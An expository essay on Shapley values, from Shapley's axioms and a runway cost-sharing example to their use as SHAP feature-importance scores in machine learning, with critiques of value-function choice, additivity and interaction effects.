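# Shapley values as a measure of feature importance, and how features differ from players in a game

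## The Shapley value and how it is applied to features

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly produced total among the players who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, and economists and political scientists have since applied it to markets, shared costs and voting power. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the same rule to score the features of a predictive model, which are the input variables (such as age, income or blood pressure) from which the model computes its output. They treat a large score as a sign that the feature is important.

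### Dividing the worth of a game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives every coalition S (any subset of the players) a number v(S). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described v(S) as the amount the coalition can win whatever the other players do. He noted that a single number per coalition makes sense only if the players measure utility on the same scale and can pass it freely to one another, as they can with money.

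Suppose player 1 earns v(1) = 10 alone, player 2 earns v(2) = 20 alone, and the two earn v(both) = 50 together. To split the 50, the players join one at a time, and each receives their marginal contribution, which is the change in v when they join. If player 1 joins first, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets the remaining 40. If player 2 joins first, player 2 gets 20 and player 1 gets 30. There is no reason to favor either order, so the Shapley value averages them: (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for player 1 and (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for player 2. Each player gets what they would earn alone plus half of the extra 20 they earn together.

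With n players there are n! possible orders, and the Shapley value of player i is the average over all of them:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ], where P is the set of players who come before i in that order.

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i. If that set is S, its members can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Counting them together gives the subset formula, which is the form that most papers print:

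φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game of three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 to the empty coalition, 7 to player 2 alone, 7 to player 3 alone, and 2 to players 2 and 3 together. The weights on these four contributions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so player 1 receives 16/3, or about 5.33. The other two receive about 8.33 and 11.33. Each player receives less than they earn alone, because the stand-alone amounts sum to 32 and there is only 25 to share.

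### The axioms and the theorem

Shapley justified averaging over orders by writing down conditions, or axioms, that a division of the total should meet and showing that only this rule meets them. The modern version of his argument uses four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the value of all players together, minus the value of the empty coalition | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) |
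| Symmetry | Two players with the same marginal contributions get the same share | if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Dummy | A player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero | if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | The shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

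*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) illustrates two of the axioms with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one each. A coalition with at least 51 votes is worth 1, and any other is worth 0. Any two of the three biggest parties can pass a law, so the party with 5 seats makes the same marginal contributions as a party with 46, and by symmetry all three get 1/3. The one-seat parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so by the dummy axiom they get 0.

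Shapley's theorem states that exactly one rule, the average over orders, satisfies all four axioms on every game. The proof of uniqueness starts with a simple game in which a coalition earns an amount c if it includes every member of a fixed coalition T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are dummies, so they get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by efficiency each gets c divided by the size of T. Any game whose empty coalition is worth zero can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such simple games, one for each T, so additivity fixes the shares in the whole game. Game theorists call the amount c for each T its *dividend*, which is what T produces beyond everything its smaller sub-coalitions already produce. A player's Shapley value is therefore the sum of the player's equal shares of every dividend they help to create. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes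 Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives this form alongside the average over orders. In the two-player game, the dividends are 10, 20 and 20, so the shares are 10 + 10 and 20 + 10.

*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* recounts that Shapley's own proof dealt with superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions are always worth at least as much together as apart. The argument from dividends doesn't require this. That matters for models because one feature can cancel the effect of another, so the game may not be superadditive.

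Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least normative content and treats it as a mathematical convenience that keeps the solution simple to compute. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without it. He replaced both additivity and the dummy axiom with the condition that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition also leads to the Shapley value.

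### A model has no value function of its own

To apply the Shapley value to a model f, the analyst treats the features as players. The coalition S is then the set of features treated as present or known, and v(S) should be what the model produces with only those features. A team can still work when a member is absent, and an observer can record what it earns. But a fitted model is a function of all its inputs, and most models return nothing sensible if one is blank. The analyst therefore has to supply a rule for filling in the missing features, and four rules are in common use. In the formulas below, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, x_S is its values for the features in S, and X is a random member of the population.

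*Refit.* Train a new model f_S on the features in S alone, and let v(S) be how well its predictions match the observed outcomes y:

v(S) = fit( y, f_S(X_S) )

The measure of fit is often R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the model accounts for.

*Conditional.* Keep the one fitted model and average its output over those members of the population who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

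*Interventional.* Keep the known values fixed and draw the others from the population without regard to them:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

*Baseline.* Choose a reference input b, and let its values stand in for the absent features:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Suppose a clinic's model gives 10 risk points for smoking, 20 for high blood pressure, and another 20 for having both. A patient who smokes and has high blood pressure therefore scores 50. Among the clinic's patients, 40% have both risk factors, 40% have neither, 10% only smoke, and 10% only have high blood pressure.

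With the healthy patient as the baseline, v is 0, 10, 20 and 50, as in the two-player game above, so the Shapley values are 20 and 30. The conditional rule starts from the clinic's average score of 23. Four in five smokers also have high blood pressure, so the average score among smokers, which is v(smoking), is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. The interventional rule disregards the link between the two conditions. Half of all patients have high blood pressure, so v(smoking) is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. For the refit, suppose that the recorded outcomes equal the risk points.

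| Value function | v(none) | v(smoking) | v(pressure) | v(both) | Smoking's score | Pressure's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refit (R²) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Conditional | 23 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Interventional | 23 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 11 | 16 |
| Baseline (neither condition) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The lower three rows concern the same prediction by the same model for the same patient. Blood pressure scores 50% higher than smoking under two of the rules (roughly, in the interventional case), but only about a sixth higher under the conditional rule. Changing the baseline also changes the result. If the reference patient also has both conditions, every coalition is worth 50 and both scores are zero.

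### One prediction or a whole population

The refit row measures global importance, which is how much each feature helps to predict outcomes across all patients, while the conditional, interventional and baseline rows measure local importance, which is the part each feature plays in a single prediction. The refit row is also in different units from the others.

A feature's local and global importance can differ even in a linear model. If the model has coefficients wᵢ and the features are independent, the local Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Body weight therefore gets a score of zero for a patient of exactly average weight, even if it strongly affects the model's predictions for other patients.

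Researchers often combine local scores into a global measure of importance, usually by averaging the absolute values of a feature's local scores over a dataset. Without the absolute values, the scores in the linear case would average to zero for every feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists this global use among the advantages of the local approach. One can also choose a v that is global from the start. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention the variance of the conditional expectation, v(S) = Var( E[f(X) | X_S] ), which measures how much of the variation in the model's output the features in S account for and requires no retraining. Retraining can also produce local scores if an analyst compares the retrained models' predictions for a single input instead of how well the models fit the data.

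### How the rule reached machine learning

Statisticians were averaging over orderings of predictors before they connected the method to game theory. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed scoring each predictor in a linear regression by how much it increases R² when added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the predictors. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin described the same method in terms of a cooperative game. Both versions measured importance across the whole dataset rather than for individual predictions, and both required refitting the regression with different subsets of predictors.

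Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the method to single predictions around 2010. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports that they first retrained the model on every subset of features, then moved to one fitted model under the assumption that features are uniform and independent. Reducing computation is an obvious reason for the move. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the refit rule requires training a new model for each. With one fitted model, computing v(S) only requires further runs of that model, and a random sample of joining orders is enough to approximate the average. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick independently proposed almost the same sampling scheme as part of a broader framework called Quantitative Input Influence.

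*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the version that became standard, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), and software was published with it. Lundberg and Lee started from the observation that several existing methods explain a prediction as a sum of a constant and one score for each feature present. These methods include LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output on a reference input. Lundberg and Lee required such a sum to have three properties. Local accuracy, which is efficiency for one prediction, means that the constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same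 in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall. Building on Young's version of the theorem, they proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

They defined SHAP with the conditional value function as v. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they then allowed an approximation that treats the features as independent, which gives the interventional value function. A further approximation treats the model as linear and replaces the absent features with their averages, which gives a baseline value function. The interventional and baseline functions therefore serve as approximations to the conditional one, and they are exact only if their assumptions hold. In the clinic example, where smoking and blood pressure are correlated, assuming independence changes the scores from 12.5 and 14.5 to 11 and 16.

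### Why its proponents wanted it

The theorem was SHAP's main appeal. Before 2017, practitioners who wanted a score for each feature had a growing list of methods, with settings chosen by rule of thumb, and little basis for choosing among them. Lundberg and Lee could argue that any additive method whose scores differ from the Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. They showed, for instance, that LIME's usual weighting of perturbed inputs does not recover the Shapley values, and they derived the weighting that does. They also reported user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than the alternatives did.

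Shapley values also address a practical problem, which is that the effect of removing a feature depends on which other features remain. In the clinic example, with the healthy baseline, smoking adds 10 points on its own and 30 points on top of high blood pressure, and there is no obvious reason to call either figure *the* effect of smoking. Averaging over all orders avoids having to choose. The scores also add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the starting point. Il Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this last property explains SHAP's appeal more than the other axioms do, which is plausible. Someone who has to explain why a model gave a score of 50 when the average is 23 will find it useful to have the 27-point difference divided among the features.

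Sundararajan and Najmi criticise much of current practice, but they also think the axioms make a strong case for the Shapley value. They object to using the uniqueness result to defend a particular set of scores. They consider the claim of uniqueness "meaningless" because the published methods divide different value functions and produce very different numbers. The original SHAP paper, they point out, justified the division by the axioms but gave no such justification for dividing conditional expectations. As worded, Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only for a given way of representing absent features. Il Idrissi and colleagues add that no rule of division can repair a badly chosen value function, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods.

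Shapley's theorem fixes each player's share for a given v, the function that assigns a value to every coalition, but it doesn't determine which v to use. This is hardly a problem for Shapley's players, because what a coalition can earn is a fact about the players and their situation. When the players are features, the analyst has to choose v. Anyone applying the Shapley value to a model therefore has to ask which v, if any, makes a feature's share a measure of how much that feature matters, and in what sense of "matters".

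## What the axioms mean when airlines share a runway

Shapley's axioms are easiest to defend when the players are people or firms that have to share a cost. The standard example is an airport that has to recover the cost of a runway from the airlines that use it. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows how to calculate the Shapley value for problems of this kind. Suppose airline A flies small planes that need a runway costing 3 million, airline B needs a longer one costing 6 million, and airline C needs the longest, costing 12 million. A runway long enough for C serves all three, so the airport builds that one. The value function v(S) is now the cost of the longest runway that any member of coalition S needs.

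Splitting the cost of 12 equally would charge airline A 4, more than it would pay for its own runway. A better idea is to treat the runway as three stretches and split the cost of each among the airlines that need it.

| Stretch of runway | Cost | A pays | B pays | C pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the length A needs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From there to the length B needs | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
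| From there to the length C needs | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Whole runway | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Averaging over joining orders gives the same shares. B adds 6 to the cost if it joins first (two of the six orders), 3 if it joins after A but before C (one order), and nothing if it joins after C (three orders), for an average of 15/6 = 2.5. Littlechild and Owen showed that a simple rule already proposed for airport landing charges produces exactly the Shapley value, so the division can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the theorem.

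### A reason for each axiom

Efficiency means that the airlines' shares add up to the runway's full cost, which is 12. It holds here because the contractor has to be paid. Shares totaling 11 would leave someone to cover the missing 1, while shares totaling 13 would charge the airlines for something nobody built.

Symmetry applies to the stretch of runway that all three airlines need. C's bigger planes don't make that stretch more expensive, so the three airlines are equally responsible for its cost. If the airport charged one of them more for it, that airline could demand a reason.

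Under the dummy axiom, A pays nothing for tarmac that its planes never use. The last 6 million is for a stretch that only C needs, so if A paid any of it, A would be subsidizing C.

The case for additivity is less obvious. Suppose the airport sends one bill for the whole runway and divides it in proportion to what each airline would have paid alone, which is 3:6:12. A then pays about 1.71. If the airport instead bills each stretch separately and divides each bill by the same rule, A pays 1. A's charge therefore depends on whether the airport sends one bill or several. Additivity rules this out because it requires each airline's shares of the separate bills to add up to its share of the combined bill.

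*A value for n-person games* stated its axioms for games in general, but one can also argue for them in the specific case of a shared runway. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* starts from the runway problem, lists natural properties that a division of the cost ought to have, and finds that only the Shapley value has them all. The shares also meet a condition in *Airport Problems* (2014) that no airline should pay more than it would alone. Pairs of airlines have no reason to build their own runway either. For example, A and B together pay 3.5, while a runway of their own would cost them 6.

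B could still dispute the result, arguing that C earns far more per landing and should pay more for the stretches they share. The Shapley value does not reflect this difference in earnings, because it depends only on v. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, points out that Shapley listed this property as a separate axiom in a 1951 working paper and later built it into the definition. Whether or not B is right, the dispute is about fairness between parties who stand to lose money.

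### What a share is worth to a player

Shapley's 1953 paper presented the value as a way for players to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) also describes it as an evaluation of a player's prospects made in advance. On this reading, 2.5 is the runway cost B should expect when it decides whether to serve the airport.

*The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) made the idea precise by considering a person who can compare positions in different games, such as being B in the runway game, and gambles over those positions. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns each option a number so that this person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Roth proved that the Shapley value of a position equals its utility to the person if and only if the person is neutral to two kinds of risk.

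A player who is neutral to ordinary risk is indifferent between a coin toss that picks one of two games and a single game in which every coalition's value is the average of its values in the two. Strategic risk is the risk involved in bargaining. If r players can share a prize of 1 only when all of them agree, a player who is neutral to strategic risk would accept 1/r for certain instead of bargaining for a share. Someone who expects to do badly in negotiations would accept less, so the Shapley value overstates what the game is worth to them.

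Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposed measuring a player's exposure to bargaining by the variance of its marginal contribution across joining orders. In the runway game, the standard deviation is about 2.7 for both B and C. That is about a third of C's share of 8.5 but more than B's entire share of 2.5, so a cautious airline in B's position might well pay more than 2.5 to settle in advance.

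Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) gives a different account of the value, based on the threat players might make to withdraw from every joint arrangement if the others ignore their demands. Myerson called contributions *balanced* if, for any two players, each loses the same amount when the other withdraws. The runway shares have this property.

| Who withdraws | A pays | B pays | C pays |
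| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| A | – | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1.5 | – | 10.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 4.5 | – |

If B leaves, C pays 2 more, and if C leaves, B pays 2 more. If A leaves, B and C each pay 0.5 more, and if either B or C leaves, A pays 0.5 more.

McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, note that the Shapley value is the only efficient division with balanced contributions, and suggest reading this as a defence of the claim that rational bargainers would arrive at it. When Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik wrote in 1969 that the value addresses fair division, they meant a division that takes account of each person's strategic opportunities and bargaining position. On McQuillin and Sugden's reading, a fair share is roughly what a player could expect from rational bargaining, so an adviser can recommend it to the players as the best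 they could reasonably hope to get by holding out.

### Features in place of airlines

In the clinic example with the healthy baseline, smoking alone was worth 10 points, high blood pressure alone 20 and both together 50, which gave Shapley values of 20 and 30. The arithmetic is the same as for the airlines, but most of the reasons for doing it no longer apply.

| | Airlines | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
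| The total | A bill that somebody has to pay | An output that nobody pays or collects |
| A share | Money that changes hands | A number in a report |
| Interests | Each airline wants a smaller share | Smoking is no better off with a score of 10 than with 30 |
| Withdrawal | An airline can leave | The analyst leaves a feature out of a calculation |
| A coalition | Airlines that could build their own runway | An input, an average or a refitted model that the analyst constructs |
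| One player | A firm that makes decisions and pays | A column in a dataset, which the analyst could split or duplicate |

People such as the patient, the doctor and perhaps a regulator have a stake in the scores, but they aren't the players, and the axioms don't protect them.

The Shapley value uses every coalition, including those that never form. A and B will never build their own runway for 6, but the fact that they could limits what they would accept from C. A model given only the patient's smoking status is not a fallback option for the smoking feature in this way. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, raise a version of this objection from statistics. They say that most models fitted to a subset of the features predict badly, and that it isn't clear why a measure of importance should depend on how those models behave.

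The balanced contributions equation still holds. Without high blood pressure, smoking's score would be 10 instead of 20, and without smoking, high blood pressure's score would be 20 instead of 30. Each raises the other's score by 10, half of the extra 20 points the model gives for having both. The equation correctly describes how the rule handles an interaction, but it no longer describes a balance of threats, so it gives no reason to prefer the rule.

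Roth's theorem is even less useful here. In *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009), he recalls teaching game theory and being unable to explain which comparisons between Shapley values were meaningful if the value was supposed to be a utility. He resolved this by asking whose preferences the numbers represent. Verdinelli and Wasserman raise a similar difficulty with features when they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature whose score is ten times another's is ten times as important. For airlines the answer is easy, since C's 8.5 and B's 2.5 are sums of money. Roth's answer for players in general depends on preferences between games and gambles, so it doesn't apply to features, which have no preferences.

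### Whether the players have to be agents

A defender of Shapley scores can reply that none of this matters, because the theorem concerns functions on the subsets of a finite set and its proof doesn't refer to interests, threats or payments. People who share costs also already divide them among things, such as landings, that have no more interests than a blood pressure reading does. In the landing-charge rule, as Wikipedia's *Airport problem* describes it, the airport divides the cost of each stretch of runway among landings, and *Airport Problems* says that its agents are airlines "or rather plane movements".

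Epidemiologists have also applied the Shapley value to factors that are not agents. Kargin reports a 1997 study in which Land and Gefeller attributed heart attacks to smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol level. Without any of these factors, the incidence of heart attacks would be 77% lower. The value assigns 40.5 of these 77 percentage points to LDL cholesterol, 21.1 to smoking, 8.0 to VLDL and 7.4 to HDL.

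Dubey's paper also supports the reply, because it extends the runway argument to every game. He proves that one can represent any game v as a set of facilities, each with a fixed cost and a fixed list of users. A coalition's value is the total cost of the facilities that at least one member uses, and splitting each facility's cost equally among its users always gives the Shapley value. Dubey asked high school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians who knew no game theory how to split the costs, and all of them thought the equal split was obvious.

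The clinic's game can be described in terms of facilities too. One facility is used only by smoking and costs 30, another is used only by high blood pressure and costs 40, and a third is used by both and costs −20, which is in effect a refund. Smoking alone then comes to 30 − 20 = 10, high blood pressure alone to 40 − 20 = 20, and both together to 30 + 40 − 20 = 50. Splitting the refund equally gives smoking a Shapley value of 30 − 10 = 20 and high blood pressure a Shapley value of 40 − 10 = 30.

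These points show that the Shapley value is well defined for features and that no one needs to pretend features bargain. But the theorem only shows that anyone who wants the four axioms must accept this division. The reasons for wanting them came from the players' interests. A landing has no interests, but an airline pays for each one, and if the airport overcharges small planes, their owners can complain. If the clinic paid two laboratories for their measurements according to the features' scores, fairness would matter again, because the laboratories would be the players. Ordinarily, nobody is paid or charged according to feature scores.

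Dubey's lay people found the equal split obvious because they were dividing a cost among users with equal claims. Nobody has a claim to the clinic's refund of 20 points, so dividing it in proportion to the two private facilities, which gives smoking about 21.4 and high blood pressure about 28.6, would wrong nobody. A doctor could still complain that one pair of numbers is *misleading*, but that complaint would have to rest on a fact about the model or the patient that the numbers misstate, not on fairness.

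The heart attack study applies an idea from bargaining where it doesn't belong. Kargin computed the variance across joining orders for the four risk factors and used it as a test of statistical significance, concluding that only LDL and smoking had significant effects. This variance describes a real uncertainty for someone about to enter a negotiation, but risk factors don't join in a random order. Here it measures how much a factor's contribution depends on which other factors are present. Unlike sampling error, it would not shrink if more patients were studied.

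There is still a case for keeping symmetry. McQuillin and Sugden remark that if only arbitrary labels identify the players, treating equals equally is unavoidable. The same holds for features. A score that gives different values to two features with identical marginal contributions must use something other than v, and if the analyst has no other information, the difference is arbitrary. Often, though, the analyst does know more. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a proposal by Frye and colleagues to weight the joining orders by what is already known about which features causally influence which. This breaks symmetry for a good reason and treats no feature unjustly.

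### Whether importance has to add up

Il Idrissi and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They argue that the axioms govern only the aggregation, the step that reduces the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions to n scores, and that most of the axioms do little to justify using those scores to interpret a model. They make an exception for efficiency, because it connects the scores to the quantity under study. They recommend first choosing a quantity, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's output, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are present, and finally a rule for dividing it.

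Many rules are efficient. If smoking joins first with probability p, its average contribution is 10p + 30(1 − p), and high blood pressure gets the rest of the 50. Every p gives an efficient division, with smoking's score anywhere from 10 to 30, and the Shapley value is the case p = 1/2. The choice of rule matters, though Il Idrissi and colleagues may be right that it is less crucial than the choice of v. In one of their examples, a model adds two features and doesn't use a third, which is correlated with one of them. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley shares of the output's variance are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. A rival rule, proportional marginal effects, gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either rule.

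Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that importance should add up. They argue that one might well expect it not to when features interact. They prefer a slightly modified version of LOCO (leave out covariates), which in its basic form is the loss of predictive accuracy when the analyst drops one feature and refits the model. In the clinic example, dropping smoking lowers R² from 1 to 0.85, and dropping high blood pressure lowers it to 0.69. The losses of 0.15 and 0.31 sum to 0.46, which leaves more than half of the R² unassigned. Each loss still measures how much predictive accuracy the clinic would lose by not recording that condition.

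Charging each airline what its absence would save would be unacceptable for a runway because it would not cover the cost. If either A or B stays away, the airport still has to build the whole runway for C and saves nothing. If C stays away, it saves 6 million. The charges would be 0, 0 and 6 million, leaving the airport 6 million short. With features, leaving the other 0.54 unassigned creates no shortfall, because nobody has to collect it.

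Verdinelli and Wasserman write about importance over a whole population, but their doubt also applies to a single prediction, where efficiency is most attractive because somebody wants to know how a score of 50 came about. Removing smoking lowers the patient's score from 50 to 20, a drop of 30. Removing high blood pressure instead lowers it to 10, a drop of 40. The drops can validly add up to 70 because the same 20 points disappear in either case and are counted twice. Each feature can be responsible for a drop of that size, even though two airlines could not collect 30 and 40 from a fund of 50.

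Efficiency is therefore a reasonable requirement for a breakdown of the score, but a doubtful one for a measure of importance. Someone who wants a breakdown can use the Shapley value as an accounting rule, since it distributes all 50 points and meets the other three axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman mention that it can also be described without players, as the additive approximation closest to v under a particular set of weights. In the clinic, 20 and 30 are the numbers summing to 50 that are closest, in squared distance, to the 10 and 20 that each condition gives alone. The analyst can't carry over from the runway the claim that 20 and 30 are the *fair* shares, because smoking and high blood pressure have no claim on the 50 points.

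## Features that add up and features that interact

A Shapley value can still describe a model accurately even if it isn't a fair share of anything, and in the simplest models it does. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat from its size and its distance from the city centre, and that these two features are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The conditional and interventional value functions then agree, because fixing one feature doesn't change the distribution of the other.

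### Models that add up

Let the predicted rent be 200 + 10 × (size in square metres) − 50 × (distance in kilometres). If the average flat is 60 square metres and 6 kilometres out, the average prediction is 500. For a flat of 75 square metres, 5 kilometres out, the prediction is 700, which leaves a gap of 200 to explain.

For any linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, each known feature contributes its actual term and each unknown feature contributes its average:

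v(S) = β₀ + Σ over j in S of βⱼxⱼ + Σ over j not in S of βⱼE[Xⱼ]

When feature i joins, the term βᵢE[Xᵢ] becomes βᵢxᵢ and every other term stays as it was. The marginal contribution is therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The coalition S has dropped out, so feature i adds the same amount in every joining order, and the average over orders is that amount. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give this derivation in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Although they are among the method's sharper critics, they accept that the score matches common intuition here. In the rent model, size scores 10 × 15 = 150 and distance scores −50 × (−1) = 50. If the flat had average size, its predicted rent would be 150 lower, whatever its distance from the centre. The distance score can be read the same way.

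The terms don't have to be linear. If f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where each g is any function of one feature, the same cancellation gives feature i a score of gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]. Statisticians call such an f a generalized additive model, or GAM, and like it because they can plot each g as a curve and read it. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, checked the result on a GAM trained on US census data. They computed SHAP scores with the standard software and plotted them for one feature, a code for the area where a person works. The scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that with the interventional value function the result holds even when the features depend on one another.

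The score compares the flat with the average and does not show how the prediction would change if the flat's size changed. If predicted rent rose with size up to 80 square metres and fell beyond that, a flat of exactly 80 square metres would have the highest possible size score, even though making it larger or smaller would lower the prediction.

### Half of every joint effect

Il Idrissi and colleagues use the function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ as an example of a model that isn't additive. Suppose both features average zero and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only x₁ is known, and 3 when only x₂ is known. So x₁ adds 2 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, which averages to 5, while x₂ adds 3 or 9, which averages to 6. Each score is the feature's own term plus half of the joint term.

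The 5 is harder to interpret than the 150 was because it is halfway between two different effects. Resetting x₁ to its average would lower the output by 8 if x₂ kept its actual value, but by only 2 if x₂ were also at its average.

The dividends from the uniqueness proof show where the half comes from. They are called Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them in 1963 to analyse bargaining. The dividend of a coalition T is

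d(T) = Σ over all S inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

For a pair this is v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), or 11 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 6 in the example. For larger coalitions, the alternating signs subtract what the sub-coalitions produce and correct for counting some of it twice. The Shapley value adds up a feature's equal shares of these dividends:

φᵢ = Σ over all T containing i of d(T) / |T|

A reasonable argument for equal shares is that a dividend disappears if any member of T is missing, so every member is equally necessary to it. But this doesn't rule out other divisions, which can also be efficient. In the clinic example, x₁ could get anything from 2 to 8.

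Shapley values divide joint effects among the individual features, so different models can get the same scores. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), for independent features that average zero. Both models output 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. But raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. Bordt and von Luxburg observe that nobody can tell from the individual scores whether a model contains separate effects or complicated interactions.

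### Products and exclusive-or

In a pure product of independent features that average zero, the scores don't reflect the features' relative sizes. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ has an output of 1 at the input (10, 0.1). If either feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, because the known value is multiplied by an average of zero. Only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so each feature scores 0.5. Kumar and colleagues prove that in a product of d such features, every feature scores f(x)/d, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

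Whether 0.5 each is a bad answer depends on the question. Resetting either feature to zero removes the whole output, and raising either by 10% raises the output by 10%, so in these respects the two features matter equally. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output from 1 to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it. The scores don't show which feature the output is more sensitive to per unit of change.

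Kumar and colleagues blame the additivity axiom. Like Serrano, they regard it as a mathematical convenience, and they add that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. They drop it to show how much depends on it. One rule that still satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom gives dummy features what that axiom requires and splits the rest of the total equally among the other features. In the rent model, size and distance would then get 100 each instead of 150 and 50, which is useless to anyone asking what changes the rent. Additivity therefore makes the scores informative in a linear model. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values are as uninformative about a product as this crude rule is about a linear model.

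The comparison is effective, but the product's scores follow from symmetry and efficiency, not additivity. Its two features have identical marginal contributions, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes each score 0.5. Additivity matters in mixed cases such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where it requires the analyst to score the separate terms and the joint term independently and add the results. Some sums of models are also meaningful. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, and with the interventional or baseline value function, additivity ensures that the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the axiom on similar grounds, arguing that because feature scores force a linear description onto the model, they should at least preserve any linear structure it already has.

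Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is worse than the product because both features get a score of 0 when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

| Features set to 1 | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so both score 0. But changing either one alone would flip the output. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect scores 0, and people may easily assume the converse, that a feature that scores 0 has no effect.

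*Shapley Residuals* turns this into an admissions rule. Gender g and department d each take the value 1 or −1, and the model admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is positive, which happens only when g and d differ. For a woman (g = 1) applying to department 1, the result is 0 and the model rejects her. A man applying to the same department would get a 2 and be admitted. But if both features average zero, the woman's gender and department both have Shapley values of 0, so an auditor who relied on those values would miss the discrimination.

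A zero of this kind can make sense for a player who is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, depending on who is already there, because the player's average contribution is zero. But the applicant's gender and department are both already in the model's input, so there is no such uncertainty to average over.

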